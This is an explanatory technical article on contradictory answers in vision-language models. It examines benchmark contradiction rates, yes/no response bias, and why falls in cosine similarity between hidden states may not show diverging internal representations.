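# Do contradictory answers in language and vision-language models come from diverging internal representations?

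## What are contradictory answers, and what does it mean for internal representations to diverge?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. If such a model is shown two nearly identical photographs and asked "Are the two pictures the same?", it may say yes. It may also say yes when asked "Are the two pictures different?" about the same photographs in a separate run, even though the two answers cannot both be true.

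In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models these two questions. Their benchmark holds 3,000 pairs of photographs in which one picture is an altered copy of the other. For example, a bus turns from red to green, a television disappears from a living room, or a fork moves to the other side of a table. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so they know how the pictures in each pair differ. They reported that when a model contradicts itself, its internal representations for the two questions diverge in the later layers of the network, and they concluded that the contradiction comes from this divergence. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what an internal representation is and how researchers measure the distance between two of them.

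### The four possible pairs of answers

The two questions about the photographs are *paired binary questions*: two yes/no questions about the same content whose correct answers must be opposite. Two questions with two possible answers each give four combinations. For pictures that do differ, they are these:

| "Are they the same?" | "Are they different?" | Kind of answer pair |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Consistent and right |
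| Yes | No | Consistent and wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |
| No | No | Contradictory |

If the pictures are identical, the first two rows swap and the last two stay the same. So anyone can spot a contradictory pair of answers without knowing whether the pictures are identical. Lv and colleagues describe the contradiction as a yes to both questions, but a no to both is equally contradictory.

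A contradictory pair always contains exactly one right answer, so a model that contradicts itself on every pair gets 50% of the individual questions right. A model that never contradicts itself but is wrong about half of the pictures gets the same score. The *contradiction rate*, the share of question pairs that receive contradictory answers, is 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

A model can have a low contradiction rate and still be wrong about most pairs of pictures, because the rate doesn't count cases where both answers are wrong in the same way (the second row of the table). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, answered yes to "Are the two pictures the same?" for 90.1% of the hardest pairs with a single alteration, although every pair differed. Its contradiction rate on these pairs was only 12.2%, so for at least 77.9% of them it said the pictures were the same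 and then denied that they were different. It had probably missed the alteration.

### From a question to a yes or a no

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its vector after that layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the language model has 28 layers and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The *deep layers* are the ones closest to the output.

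Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other positions in the sequence, then forms a weighted mixture of what they hold. The second, the feed-forward part, transforms each token's vector separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that attention at a given position uses only that position and earlier ones.

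Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds an update to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the two steps of a layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling of the vectors along the way:

state after attention = previous state + attention(previous state)

new state = state after attention + feed-forward(state after attention)

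After any layer, the hidden state equals the token's starting vector plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the *residual stream*. An early layer's update stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Because the updates are added together, researchers can also trace a change in the hidden state to the update that caused it.

The answer comes from the end of the stack. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, explain why the last token of the prompt has a special role. Since attention only looks backwards, this is the one position that has had access to the whole question, and the model produces the first token of its reply from that position's hidden state after the final layer. (For a longer reply the model repeats the process token by token, adding each new token to its input.)

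*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the last step in full. The model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This yields one score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes/no question, what matters is how two of the scores compare:

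p(yes) / p(no) = exp(score of yes − score of no)

Each score is the dot product of the normalised state with the row for that word (the sum of the products of their matching entries). So the choice between yes and no depends only on where the normalised state lies along a single direction, the difference between the "yes" row and the "no" row. A state of 3,584 numbers can change a lot in other directions without affecting that choice, while a small shift along this direction can reverse it. The *read-out* is the series of steps that turns information in the hidden states into the answer the model gives.

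### How a picture enters the model

This machinery was not designed for pictures, but little of it has to change to handle them. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *LatentLens*. A separate network, the vision encoder, converts the picture into a sequence of vectors. A small connecting network then projects each vector into the space in which the language model represents words, and the projected vectors join the text in a single sequence. In most of their experiments, Krojer and colleagues trained only the connecting network and left the vision encoder and the language model unchanged. The resulting models still wrote reasonable captions.

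In Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The connecting network merges every four neighbouring vectors into one the length of a text vector, so each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A photograph of 560 by 420 pixels gives 1,200 squares and 300 visual tokens, and a pair gives 600 visual tokens. The question about them adds perhaps ten text tokens. As *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the design, the visual vectors sit in the language model's context like the embedding (the starting vector) of any other token. The model updates their hidden states, and the tokens of a question that comes after them can draw on them through attention.

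The textbook layer fits Qwen2.5-VL better than it fits newer Qwen models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also injects visual features directly into several layers of the language model, which adds terms to the running sum. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that three out of every four layers in the more recent Qwen3.5 use linear attention, a variant that takes less compute.

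### Comparing two runs

Suppose that a researcher runs a model once on "Are the two pictures the same?" and once on "Are the two pictures different?", and stores the hidden states from both runs. The usual way to compare two stored vectors u and v is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling v to (8, 6) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because the measure ignores length. Vectors at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), have similarity 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions have similarity −1.

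Repeating the comparison at every layer gives a similarity curve. For example, in an imaginary model with two layers and hidden states of two numbers, both runs might start from (3, 3), with similarity 1. The first layer adds (0, 1) in one run and (1, 0) in the other, which gives (3, 4) and (4, 3), with similarity 0.96. The second layer adds (2, 8) and (8, 2), which gives (5, 12) and (12, 5). Both now have length 13, so their similarity is 120/169, or about 0.71. This fall from 1 to 0.96 to 0.71 is an example of *representational divergence*, in which the hidden states that a model forms for two inputs become less similar from one layer to the next.

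The comparison also requires choosing a token. Both questions begin with "Are the two pictures" and first differ at the fifth word, which is "the" in one and "different" in the other. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so if the pictures come first in the prompt, all hidden states before the fifth word are identical in the two runs, at every layer. The 600 visual tokens in the example above would have a similarity of exactly 1. Later tokens that both prompts share, such as the question mark, start out the same and differ only after attention brings in information from the differing words. The similarity curve for the last token of the prompt therefore starts at 1 whatever the model answers, and the useful measurements are how far it falls and at which layers.

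### Probes and activation patching

Cosine similarity gives a single number for how much two states differ, but it doesn't show what the difference consists of. Researchers have two other tools for finding that out.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the right answer is yes, from hidden states alone. Ding and Zhang trained such probes on the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model. The probe scored 50%, or chance, on the starting vector, before any attention, and 98.8% by layer 4. High accuracy means that the hidden state contains the information, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it.

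*Activation patching* is an intervention that replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run, then lets the rest of the computation continue normally. If the answer changes, for example if the gap between the scores of "yes" and "no" shrinks or reverses, the replaced state had a causal effect on the answer.

### Three questions about the link

The first question is whether hidden states diverge more when a model contradicts itself than when it does not. Lv and colleagues reported that they do, though one might have guessed the reverse from the answers alone. A model that answers consistently has to say no to one question and yes to the other, so its final states must differ at least along the direction that separates yes from no. A model that says yes to both needs no such difference, so its states could be more similar.

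If diverging representations and contradictory answers are linked, the divergence might cause the contradiction, or something else might cause both, such as a picture pair in which the alteration is hard to see. A similarity curve looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires an intervention such as activation patching.

The remaining question is whether a contradiction means that the answer misreports the internal state. One of the two answers in a contradictory pair is always false, but a false answer is only a misreport if the hidden states held the right one. A misreport is a failure of *faithfulness to internal states*, the degree to which what a model says matches the information and the process inside it that bear on the answer. Text-only models can certainly give answers that differ from what their hidden states hold. On questions where the evidence provided contradicts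 common sense, Ding and Zhang's probes recovered the answer that the evidence supports about 97% of the time or better, while the models' own answers were right only about half the time. If the same happened with the photographs, the contradiction would arise in the read-out. If instead the hidden states never encoded the bus's change of colour, they would hold no correct answer for the model to misreport.

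## How often do models contradict themselves, and how much of it is a habit of saying yes?

Two thousand of the photograph pairs in SPD-Faith Bench contain a single alteration. Lv and colleagues grouped these pairs by difficulty. Easy scenes hold at most six objects, hard ones hold 17 to 38, and the altered region shrinks as difficulty rises. About 10% of the pairs are easy, 50% medium and 40% hard. The contradiction rates they measured for twelve models on these pairs, in percent, were as follows.

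| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 14.6 | 22.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.5 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5 | 21.9 | 27.2 |
| GLM-4.5V | 8.0 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 16.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19.0 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 32.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 19.2 | 22.4 | 11.8 |
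| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.5 | 29.7 | 12.5 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 23.0 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

The first five models contradict themselves more on hard pairs than on easy ones, and the other seven do so less. There are only about 200 easy pairs, so GPT-4o's 5.0% is ten contradictions, and small differences in that column mean little. But from easy to hard pairs, GPT-4o's rise of 18 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fall of 11 are too large to be chance.

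The smaller models become more consistent as the task gets harder, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the models missing more of the alterations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered yes to "Are the two pictures the same?" for 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard ones, and InternVL2.5-8B's rate rose from 86.5% to 98.4%. On hard pairs, these models more often miss the alteration under both questions, so more of their answer pairs are consistent but wrong.

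Lv and colleagues propose a different mechanism for the proprietary models (the first three in the table). They argue that when the visual signal is too weak to determine the answer, these models answer in line with whatever the question suggests and say yes both times. But rates also rise for GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-235B, which have downloadable weights, so the split isn't really between proprietary and open models. Size isn't a reliable guide either, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B shows the same fall as its 7B sibling despite being ten times as large. Differences in perception may explain the split better. Lv and colleagues also asked the models to count the differences in pairs with several alterations, and the four models that came closest to the true number are all among the five with rising rates.

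### What the yes-rates alone imply

A model's *response bias*, its tendency to say yes (or no) whatever the question asks, puts a floor under its contradiction rate. Let p be the share of pairs for which it says yes to "same?" and q the share for which it says yes to "different?". Let a be the share that gets yes to both and b the share that gets no to both. Then p − a of the pairs get yes to "same?" only, and q − a get yes to "different?" only. The four shares add up to 1:

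a + (p − a) + (q − a) + b = 1, and so a − b = p + q − 1

The contradiction rate is a + b. A sum of two shares can't be smaller than the difference between them, which gives

contradiction rate ≥ |p + q − 1|

For example, a model that answers yes to each question 80% of the time must contradict itself on at least 60% of the pairs, however accurate its visual perception is. The contradiction rate also can't exceed 1 − |p − q|, because a can't exceed the smaller of p and q.

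We can use these two limits to work out how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B was consistent but wrong, which isn't obvious from its published numbers. On hard pairs, p is 90.1% and the contradiction rate is 12.2%, so q must be at least 2.3% (from the ceiling) and at most 22.1% (from the floor). That is the share of hard pairs for which the model said the pictures were different, when the right figure was 100%. It was consistent and wrong on 77.9% to 87.8% of hard pairs, compared with 53.0% to 76.0% of easy pairs. These ranges don't overlap, which supports Lv and colleagues' explanation that this model's contradictions gave way to consistent errors.

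A second calculation shows what contradiction rate to expect from a model whose two answers have nothing to do with each other. If the answers are independent, the rate is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This rate is 50% if either yes-rate is 50%, but it can be much lower. With p at 90.1% and q between 2.3% and 22.1%, it lies between 11.7% and 27.6%. The observed rate of 12.2% is near the bottom of that range. A program that ignored the photographs and randomly said yes to "same?" 90% of the time and to "different?" 3% of the time would also contradict itself on about 12% of the pairs. A low contradiction rate therefore needs to be read alongside both yes-rates, because a strong preference for one verdict is enough to produce one.

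### A possible common cause of both trends

A single explanation may account for both the rising and the falling rates. Suppose that a model detects the alteration with probability d in each run, independently of the other run, and answers as if the pictures were the same whenever it doesn't detect it. It then contradicts itself when it detects the alteration in exactly one of the two runs, which happens with probability 2d(1 − d). This probability is zero if the model always or never detects the alteration, and reaches its maximum of 50% if the model detects it half the time.

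Harder pairs lower d, the share of alterations a model notices. A model that notices most alterations starts with d near 1 and falls towards 0.5, so its contradiction rate rises. A weaker model starts below 0.5 and falls towards 0, so its contradiction rate falls. GPT-4o's contradiction rates of 5.0% and 22.8% would correspond to noticing 97% of the easy alterations and 87% of the hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's rates to noticing 91% and 75%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the yes-rates give d directly, as 24% for easy pairs and 10% for hard ones, which predicts contradiction rates of 36% and 18%. The actual rates were 23.0% and 12.2%, so the prediction is right that the rate falls but too high for both sets. It would be too high if the model is likely to miss the same alteration in both runs.

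This toy model shows that contradictions can become more common without any tendency to agree with the question. Its predictions also differ from those of Lv and colleagues' explanation. If the cause is unreliable detection, answering yes to both questions should be as common as answering no to both, and p + q should stay close to 1. If the models tend to agree with the question, yes to both should be much more common, and p + q should be well above 1. The contradiction rates of the proprietary models are consistent with either explanation.

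Most of InternVL2.5-8B's contradictions on hard pairs reflect a habit of saying yes. The model contradicted itself on 12.5% of these pairs. It said no to "same?" on only 1.6%, so it can't have said no to both questions on more than 1.6%, and at least 10.9 of the 12.5 percentage points were yes to both. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same calculation shows only that at least 2.3 of its 12.2 points were yes to both, so the habit could account for nearly all of its contradictions or for few of them.

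### Newer models and other tasks

Most of the models in SPD-Faith Bench date from 2024 and 2025. A test of 39 models, including some from 2026, comes from Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, a paper they have since updated. They adapted tests from a 1976 set used in cognitive psychology. Three of these ask whether two things match: shapes, places on a map, or cubes seen from different angles. The researchers asked each item in four ways ("A matches B", "A differs from B", and both again with A and B swapped), which gives two pairs of opposite questions per item. Some of the contradiction rates, in percent, were:

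| Model | Shapes | Maps | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 89.6 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 contradicted itself on fewer than 10% of question pairs in all three tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in two of them. Each test has fewer than a hundred pairs, so differences of a few percentage points don't matter. Again, a low contradiction rate did not mean the answers were correct. On the cubes, GPT-5.5 contradicted itself on 4 of 84 pairs, but it got all four versions right for only 57% of the 42 items. So for at least a third of the items, it gave a pair of answers that were consistent but wrong.

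The high rates are stranger. Coin-flipping would give 50%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 87.5%, wasn't just guessing. By the ceiling above, that rate means its yes-rates for "matches" and "differs" were within 12.5 points of each other, so its answer barely depended on which of the two the question asked. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same label every time. On the altered photographs, though, Gemini's rates were 16.5% to 27.2% and Qwen's were 11.4% to 19.0%, so a contradiction rate evidently depends on both the model and the task. Qwen's score of exactly 100% on three tests may also come from some quirk of the prompt or of how the researchers' software read the replies.

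*Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) contains the most similar newer test to the "same?" and "different?" one. It used both wordings with a group of vision-language models for 670 comparisons of colour or material. Unlike SPD-Faith Bench, this set includes cases where "the same" is the right answer. Asked directly, the models contradicted themselves on 31.4% of the comparisons and got both wordings right on 53.0%. The paper then had the models describe the two things separately, without seeing the question, and applied a fixed rule to the descriptions. Contradictions fell to 3.4%, largely because both answers now came from the same two descriptions. But the share with both answers right also rose, to 82.8%. The share that was consistent and wrong hardly changed (from 15.6% to 13.8%), so the gain in correct answers nearly equals the drop in contradictions. For most of these contradictions, the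 models could evidently see enough for a correct answer when they described each thing separately.

Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, tested a broader kind of consistency with a benchmark called ConVBench. It pairs each picture with two questions whose answers imply each other, such as whether a batter has hit the ball and whether the ball is flying towards or away from the batter. They call a model consistent on a pair if it gets both questions right or both wrong. GPT-4.1 was consistent on 76.8% of the pairs and got both questions right on 71.0%. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, a much smaller model, was consistent on 62.1% of the pairs, but it got both questions right on only 4.4% and both wrong on the other 57.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was consistent less often, on 53.3%, but got both questions right on 32.8%.

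### Which way the habit leans

One direct measure of response bias is the gap between a model's yes-rate and the true share of questions whose answer is yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) uses this measure on six benchmarks of paired prompts. When the two questions in a pair are opposites, the right answer to exactly one of them is yes, so the true share is always 50%. If the model's yes-rates on the two questions are p and q, its overall yes-rate is (p + q)/2 and its bias is (p + q − 1)/2. The contradiction rate must be at least twice the size of this bias. For example, a model that says yes to 60% of such questions has a bias of ten points, so it must contradict itself on at least 20% of the pairs.

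Vision-language models have often been biased towards answering "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found this bias in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on NaturalBench, a set of paired pictures and questions. After VaPR's training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes this change to improved perception and reasoning. Those improvements may explain part of it, but favouring "no" is also a bias, and the change shows that further training can shift the bias in either direction.

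On text-only tasks in English, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that models leaned towards answering no. People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and Braun tested whether language models do too. He gave five models classification tasks on legal texts and varied the wording: a neutral choice between two options (is this clause valid or void?), a plain yes/no question, "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". When the neutral choice became a yes/no question, the number of answers that rejected the first option rose by 31% to 203%. In German and Polish, he found no clear pattern.

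Braun's counts cast doubt on his conclusion that the models favour the word "no" even where it signals agreement. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposite questions, so a consistent model says yes to exactly one of them for each text, which would give 3,394 yeses for the 3,394 English texts. Llama-3.1-8B said yes to "agree" 2,279 times and to "disagree" 2,004 times, a total of 4,283, or 889 more than a consistent model would. By the bound, it contradicted itself on at least 26% of the texts, mostly by saying yes twice. Three of the other four models also said yes too often, with minimum contradiction rates of 20%, 28% and 30%, and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. Braun reached the opposite conclusion for the "disagree" question because he compared the number of no's with how often the model had rejected the first option under the neutral wording, but a no to "disagree" accepts that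 option. His English data do show that a model gives a different verdict when the format changes from a choice to a yes/no question. A bias toward the first option in the neutral format could explain that as well as a bias toward "no" could.

A larger study suggests that models have no common bias towards yes or no. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on written inferences, such as whether someone who is probably coming to a party might come. They measured bias as accuracy where yes is right minus accuracy where no is right, so a model that always says yes scores +1 and one that always says no scores −1. Fifteen models leaned towards yes and fourteen towards no, with scores ranging from −0.66 to +0.84. The direction varied even within one family. Qwen3 scored +0.84 with 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57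 with 4 billion, +0.28 with 8 billion and −0.39 with 14 billion. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance both where yes was right and where no was right.

Half of the questions in this study are opposites of the other half ("Is it true that ...?" and "Is it false that ...?"), so the bound applies here too, at least for the valid inferences. For an invalid inference, answering no to both can be reasonable because the premise doesn't settle the matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to 99.7% of the positive questions and 84.0% of the negative ones, so it contradicted itself on at least 83.7% of the pairs. The minimum is 13.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

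The figures for the stronger models probably overstate the problem, since some of the negative questions are ambiguous. In ordinary English, answering yes to "Is it not correct that she might come?" can mean that it is correct. Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 61 points less accurate on questions containing "not correct" or "not valid" than on the same questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid". They also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. The questions "same?" and "different?" avoid the ambiguity, so they are a better test than most pairs.

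### Consistent answers that ignore the picture

A model can have a contradiction rate of zero without using the images if it answers "the same" and "not different" to everything. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, checked for this kind of behaviour in five versions of two medical vision-language models, using yes/no questions about chest X-rays from two image collections. They asked each question in several paraphrases and recorded the flip rate, the share of cases in which at least one paraphrase changed the answer. They then repeated the question without the X-ray.

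LLaVA-Rad had the lowest flip rate on the PadChest collection, where it changed its answer between paraphrases in 1.5% of cases. In the other 98.5%, it gave the same answer to every paraphrase, with or without the image. MedGemma, before any extra training, had the highest flip rate on that collection, 81.7%, and gave the same answer throughout in 9.1% of cases. Across the ten combinations of model and collection, the correlation between the flip rate and the share of cases with the same answer throughout was −0.89.

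That correlation is partly arithmetic. A case must be consistent to count as "consistent and unchanged", so a model with a flip rate of 81.7% can have at most 18.3% of its cases in that category. Among consistent cases only, the share that stayed the same without the image has a correlation of about −0.57 with flip rate, based on the published counts, which is weak evidence with ten data points. PadChest also exaggerates the effect, because the correct answer is yes for 81% of its questions, so a model that does read the X-ray will often give the answer it would have guessed without it.

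The results of training are more convincing. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to give the same answer to different paraphrases of a question, then tested it on a dataset where about half of the correct answers are yes. Light training cut the flip rate from 42.9% to 20.4%, and fuller training cut it to 4.1%. Among the consistent cases, the share of answers that stayed the same without the X-ray rose from 45% to 73% and then 82%. They also swapped in other patients' X-rays. Across the models they tested, 78% to 97% of the answers that had stayed the same without the image also stayed the same with another patient's X-ray.

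Training for consistency doesn't have to end this way. Jing and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model only for giving answers that agreed with each other, not for being right, and the share of ConVBench pairs on which it got both questions right rose from 33.2% to 61.7%. The difference may lie in the questions. Paraphrases of a yes/no question all have the same answer, so a model can be consistent by always giving the same one. The paired questions in ConVBench often need different words, so a fixed reply won't make the answers agree. Opposite questions fall in between. A model that always says yes will contradict itself on them, but a model that always judges the pictures to be the same will be consistent whether or not it uses them, so consistency doesn't prove that an answer is based on the image.

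## Does a fall in cosine similarity show that the model sees the two cases differently?

When a model answered consistently, Lv and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between its hidden states for the two questions, and they read this as a sign that the model has one stable view of the photographs. When it contradicted itself, the similarity fell to about 0.83 in the deep layers, which they read as a sign that it had switched between two ways of processing them. Cosine similarity alone can't support that reading, because the same fall can occur when the model's view hasn't changed. The choice of token at which to compare the states can also produce the fall.

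### Unrelated inputs already look alike

The hidden states of a language model tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the input. This is called *anisotropy*, and a common measure of it is the average cosine similarity of random pairs of states, which would be near 0 if the states pointed equally in all directions. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared unrelated English questions in ten language models and found averages from 0.79 to 0.98, with all five Qwen models above 0.9. Other kinds of network give similar results. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports 0.92 to 0.98 for random pairs of speech clips in a model of emotional speech. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, found 0.9999 for unrelated sentences in Mamba-130M, a small language model that keeps a running memory instead of using attention.

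Park and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each similarity s with the average μ for unrelated questions at the same layer:

corrected similarity = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

After rescaling, identical states score 1 and a typical unrelated pair scores 0. With the lowest baseline they found, 0.79, similarities of 0.99 and 0.83 become 0.95 and 0.19. With Qwen3.5-9B's baseline of 0.932, they become 0.85 and −1.5, which would make two questions about the same photographs less alike than two questions on different subjects. These figures don't correct Lv and colleagues' results, since the models and probably the token positions differ. But until someone measures the baseline for the same model, layer and token position, a raw 0.83 could mean that two states are more alike than a typical unrelated pair or less alike.

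### The same fall without any change in agreement

When a cloud of points is far from the origin, all its points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, however they are scattered around the cloud's centre. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarises evidence that the vectors for words in a model's vocabulary form such a cloud, spread fairly evenly around a centre that has moved away from the origin. Hidden states also have a large shared component, and a small example shows how this affects cosine similarity.

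Suppose that two states u and v share a component s of length c. Each also has a part of its own, a for one and b for the other, of length 1. These parts are at right angles to each other and to s. Then

u · v = (s + a) · (s + b) = s · s = c²

Both states have length √(c² + 1), so

cos(u, v) = c² / (c² + 1)

For c = 10, the cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. For c = 2.2, it is 4.84/5.84, or 0.83. If we subtract the shared component, only a and b remain, and their similarity is 0 in both cases. The cosine similarity falls only because the shared component is shorter in the second case.

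If a and b have a cosine similarity r instead of being at right angles, the formula becomes (c² + r)/(c² + 1). One measured number then depends on two unknowns:

| Length of shared component (c) | Similarity of the states' own parts (r) | Measured cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | −0.23 | 0.83 |

With c = 10, two states score 0.98 even when their own parts point in opposite directions, so a large shared component can hide complete disagreement. If c stays at 2.5, the fall from 0.99 to 0.83 means that the states' own parts went from close agreement to slight opposition. Lv and colleagues have this kind of change in mind, and it may be what happened, but a shrinking shared component would fit the raw similarities equally well.

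The shared component varies a good deal in real models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the states of each token type in two text models and compared the spread of these averages with the distance of their centre from the origin. In GPT-2, the typical spread was about 0.8 of that distance in the early and middle layers and 0.3 at the last layer. These ratios correspond to c = 1.25 and c = 3.3 in the formula, so the similarity of two unrelated words would rise from 0.61 to 0.92 without their own parts becoming more alike. In Gemma-2, the ratio settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers, which gives a similarity of about 0.7.

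But a trend with depth can't explain Lv and colleagues' result, because they compared consistent and contradictory pairs at the same layers. The shared component could explain it only if that component were smaller, relative to the rest of the state, when the model contradicts itself.

### A few dimensions can decide the result

A few very large entries in the hidden state could cause this. For example, two states of 3,584 numbers might both have 100 in the same position, while their other 3,583 entries have a typical size of 1 and are unrelated. Their cosine similarity is then about 10,000/13,583, or 0.74, nearly all of it from that one position. If the 100 drops to 50 in one of the states, the similarity falls to 0.55, although the other entries haven't changed.

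In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this pattern in four language models of that period. They measured how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine similarity of random word pairs. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three dimensions accounted for 97% of it. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for over 99%.

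A dimension that is large but constant would do limited harm, since it would raise every similarity by about the same amount and the other dimensions would still determine the differences between pairs. So Timkey and van Schijndel also tested what drives those differences. After they deleted one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the similarities computed from the other 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones, which means that the deleted dimension had almost entirely determined which pairs counted as similar.

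The dominant dimensions had much less influence on the models' predictions than on cosine similarity. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted words. The gap was smaller in BERT. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, which have little to do with meaning. A fall in similarity can therefore come from a part of the model's internal state that hardly affects the answer.

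Vision-language models also have large entries of this kind. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) studied 25 of them in *Mind the Spike*, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all built on text models in which a few fixed dimensions reach thousands of times the typical size, usually at the first token. In ten of the 25, some image tokens also developed such spikes. In nine of those ten, the researchers could create or remove the spikes by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, and the yes/no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts. For one photograph, the change raised the largest entry from 204 to 19,628 times the typical size, and the model still answered "cheese".

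Lv and colleagues ask both questions about the same photographs, so if the photographs come first in the prompt, any image spikes are identical in the two runs. But only some photographs produce spikes. If a researcher averages the states over all tokens, the two averages will share a larger component when the photograph produces a spike, so their cosine similarity will be closer to 1 whether or not the model contradicts itself.

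Averaging over tokens can also make the measure useless. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) at first averaged over all tokens and found a similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random ones. The first token dominated the average and had to be excluded for Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. Consistent with this, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the state of the spiking token in Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same direction whatever the input. A similarity as low as 0.83 suggests that Lv and colleagues avoided this problem.

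### Subtracting the mean

The standard remedy is to subtract the average state over many inputs from each state before computing the cosine. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this lowered the mean similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model.

Du (2026) includes this step in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*. He wrote 50 pairs of similar maths questions, one with an answer and one without, such as the next prime after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime. He averaged the last-layer states over each prompt, before the model had written anything, and subtracted the mean of all prompts. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answerable questions had a cosine similarity of 0.32 to 0.35 with their own average, and the unanswerable ones had a similarity of about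 −0.05 with that same average. Ten pairs of factual questions showed no reliable gap.

Du had removed the mean, so a direction common to all his prompts can't explain the gap in the maths questions. But he says he couldn't rule out that the unanswerable questions are oddly worded, or that their states are more scattered rather than shifted in a consistent direction. Both explanations would also apply to contradictory answers about photographs.

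The mean has to come from many inputs, because two states centred on their own average always point in exactly opposite directions, giving a similarity of −1. Subtracting a single mean taken over both questions leaves in place any consistent difference between "same?" and "different?". Using a separate mean for each question removes that difference in wording, so what remains is closer to the model's response to these particular photographs, which is what we want to measure. Neither approach removes the similarity that comes from both runs showing the same bus on the same street, and neither should, since that similarity is real agreement.

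Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary widely around their mean. They solved the problem by also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, and similarities then matched human judgements of word meaning better in almost every layer.

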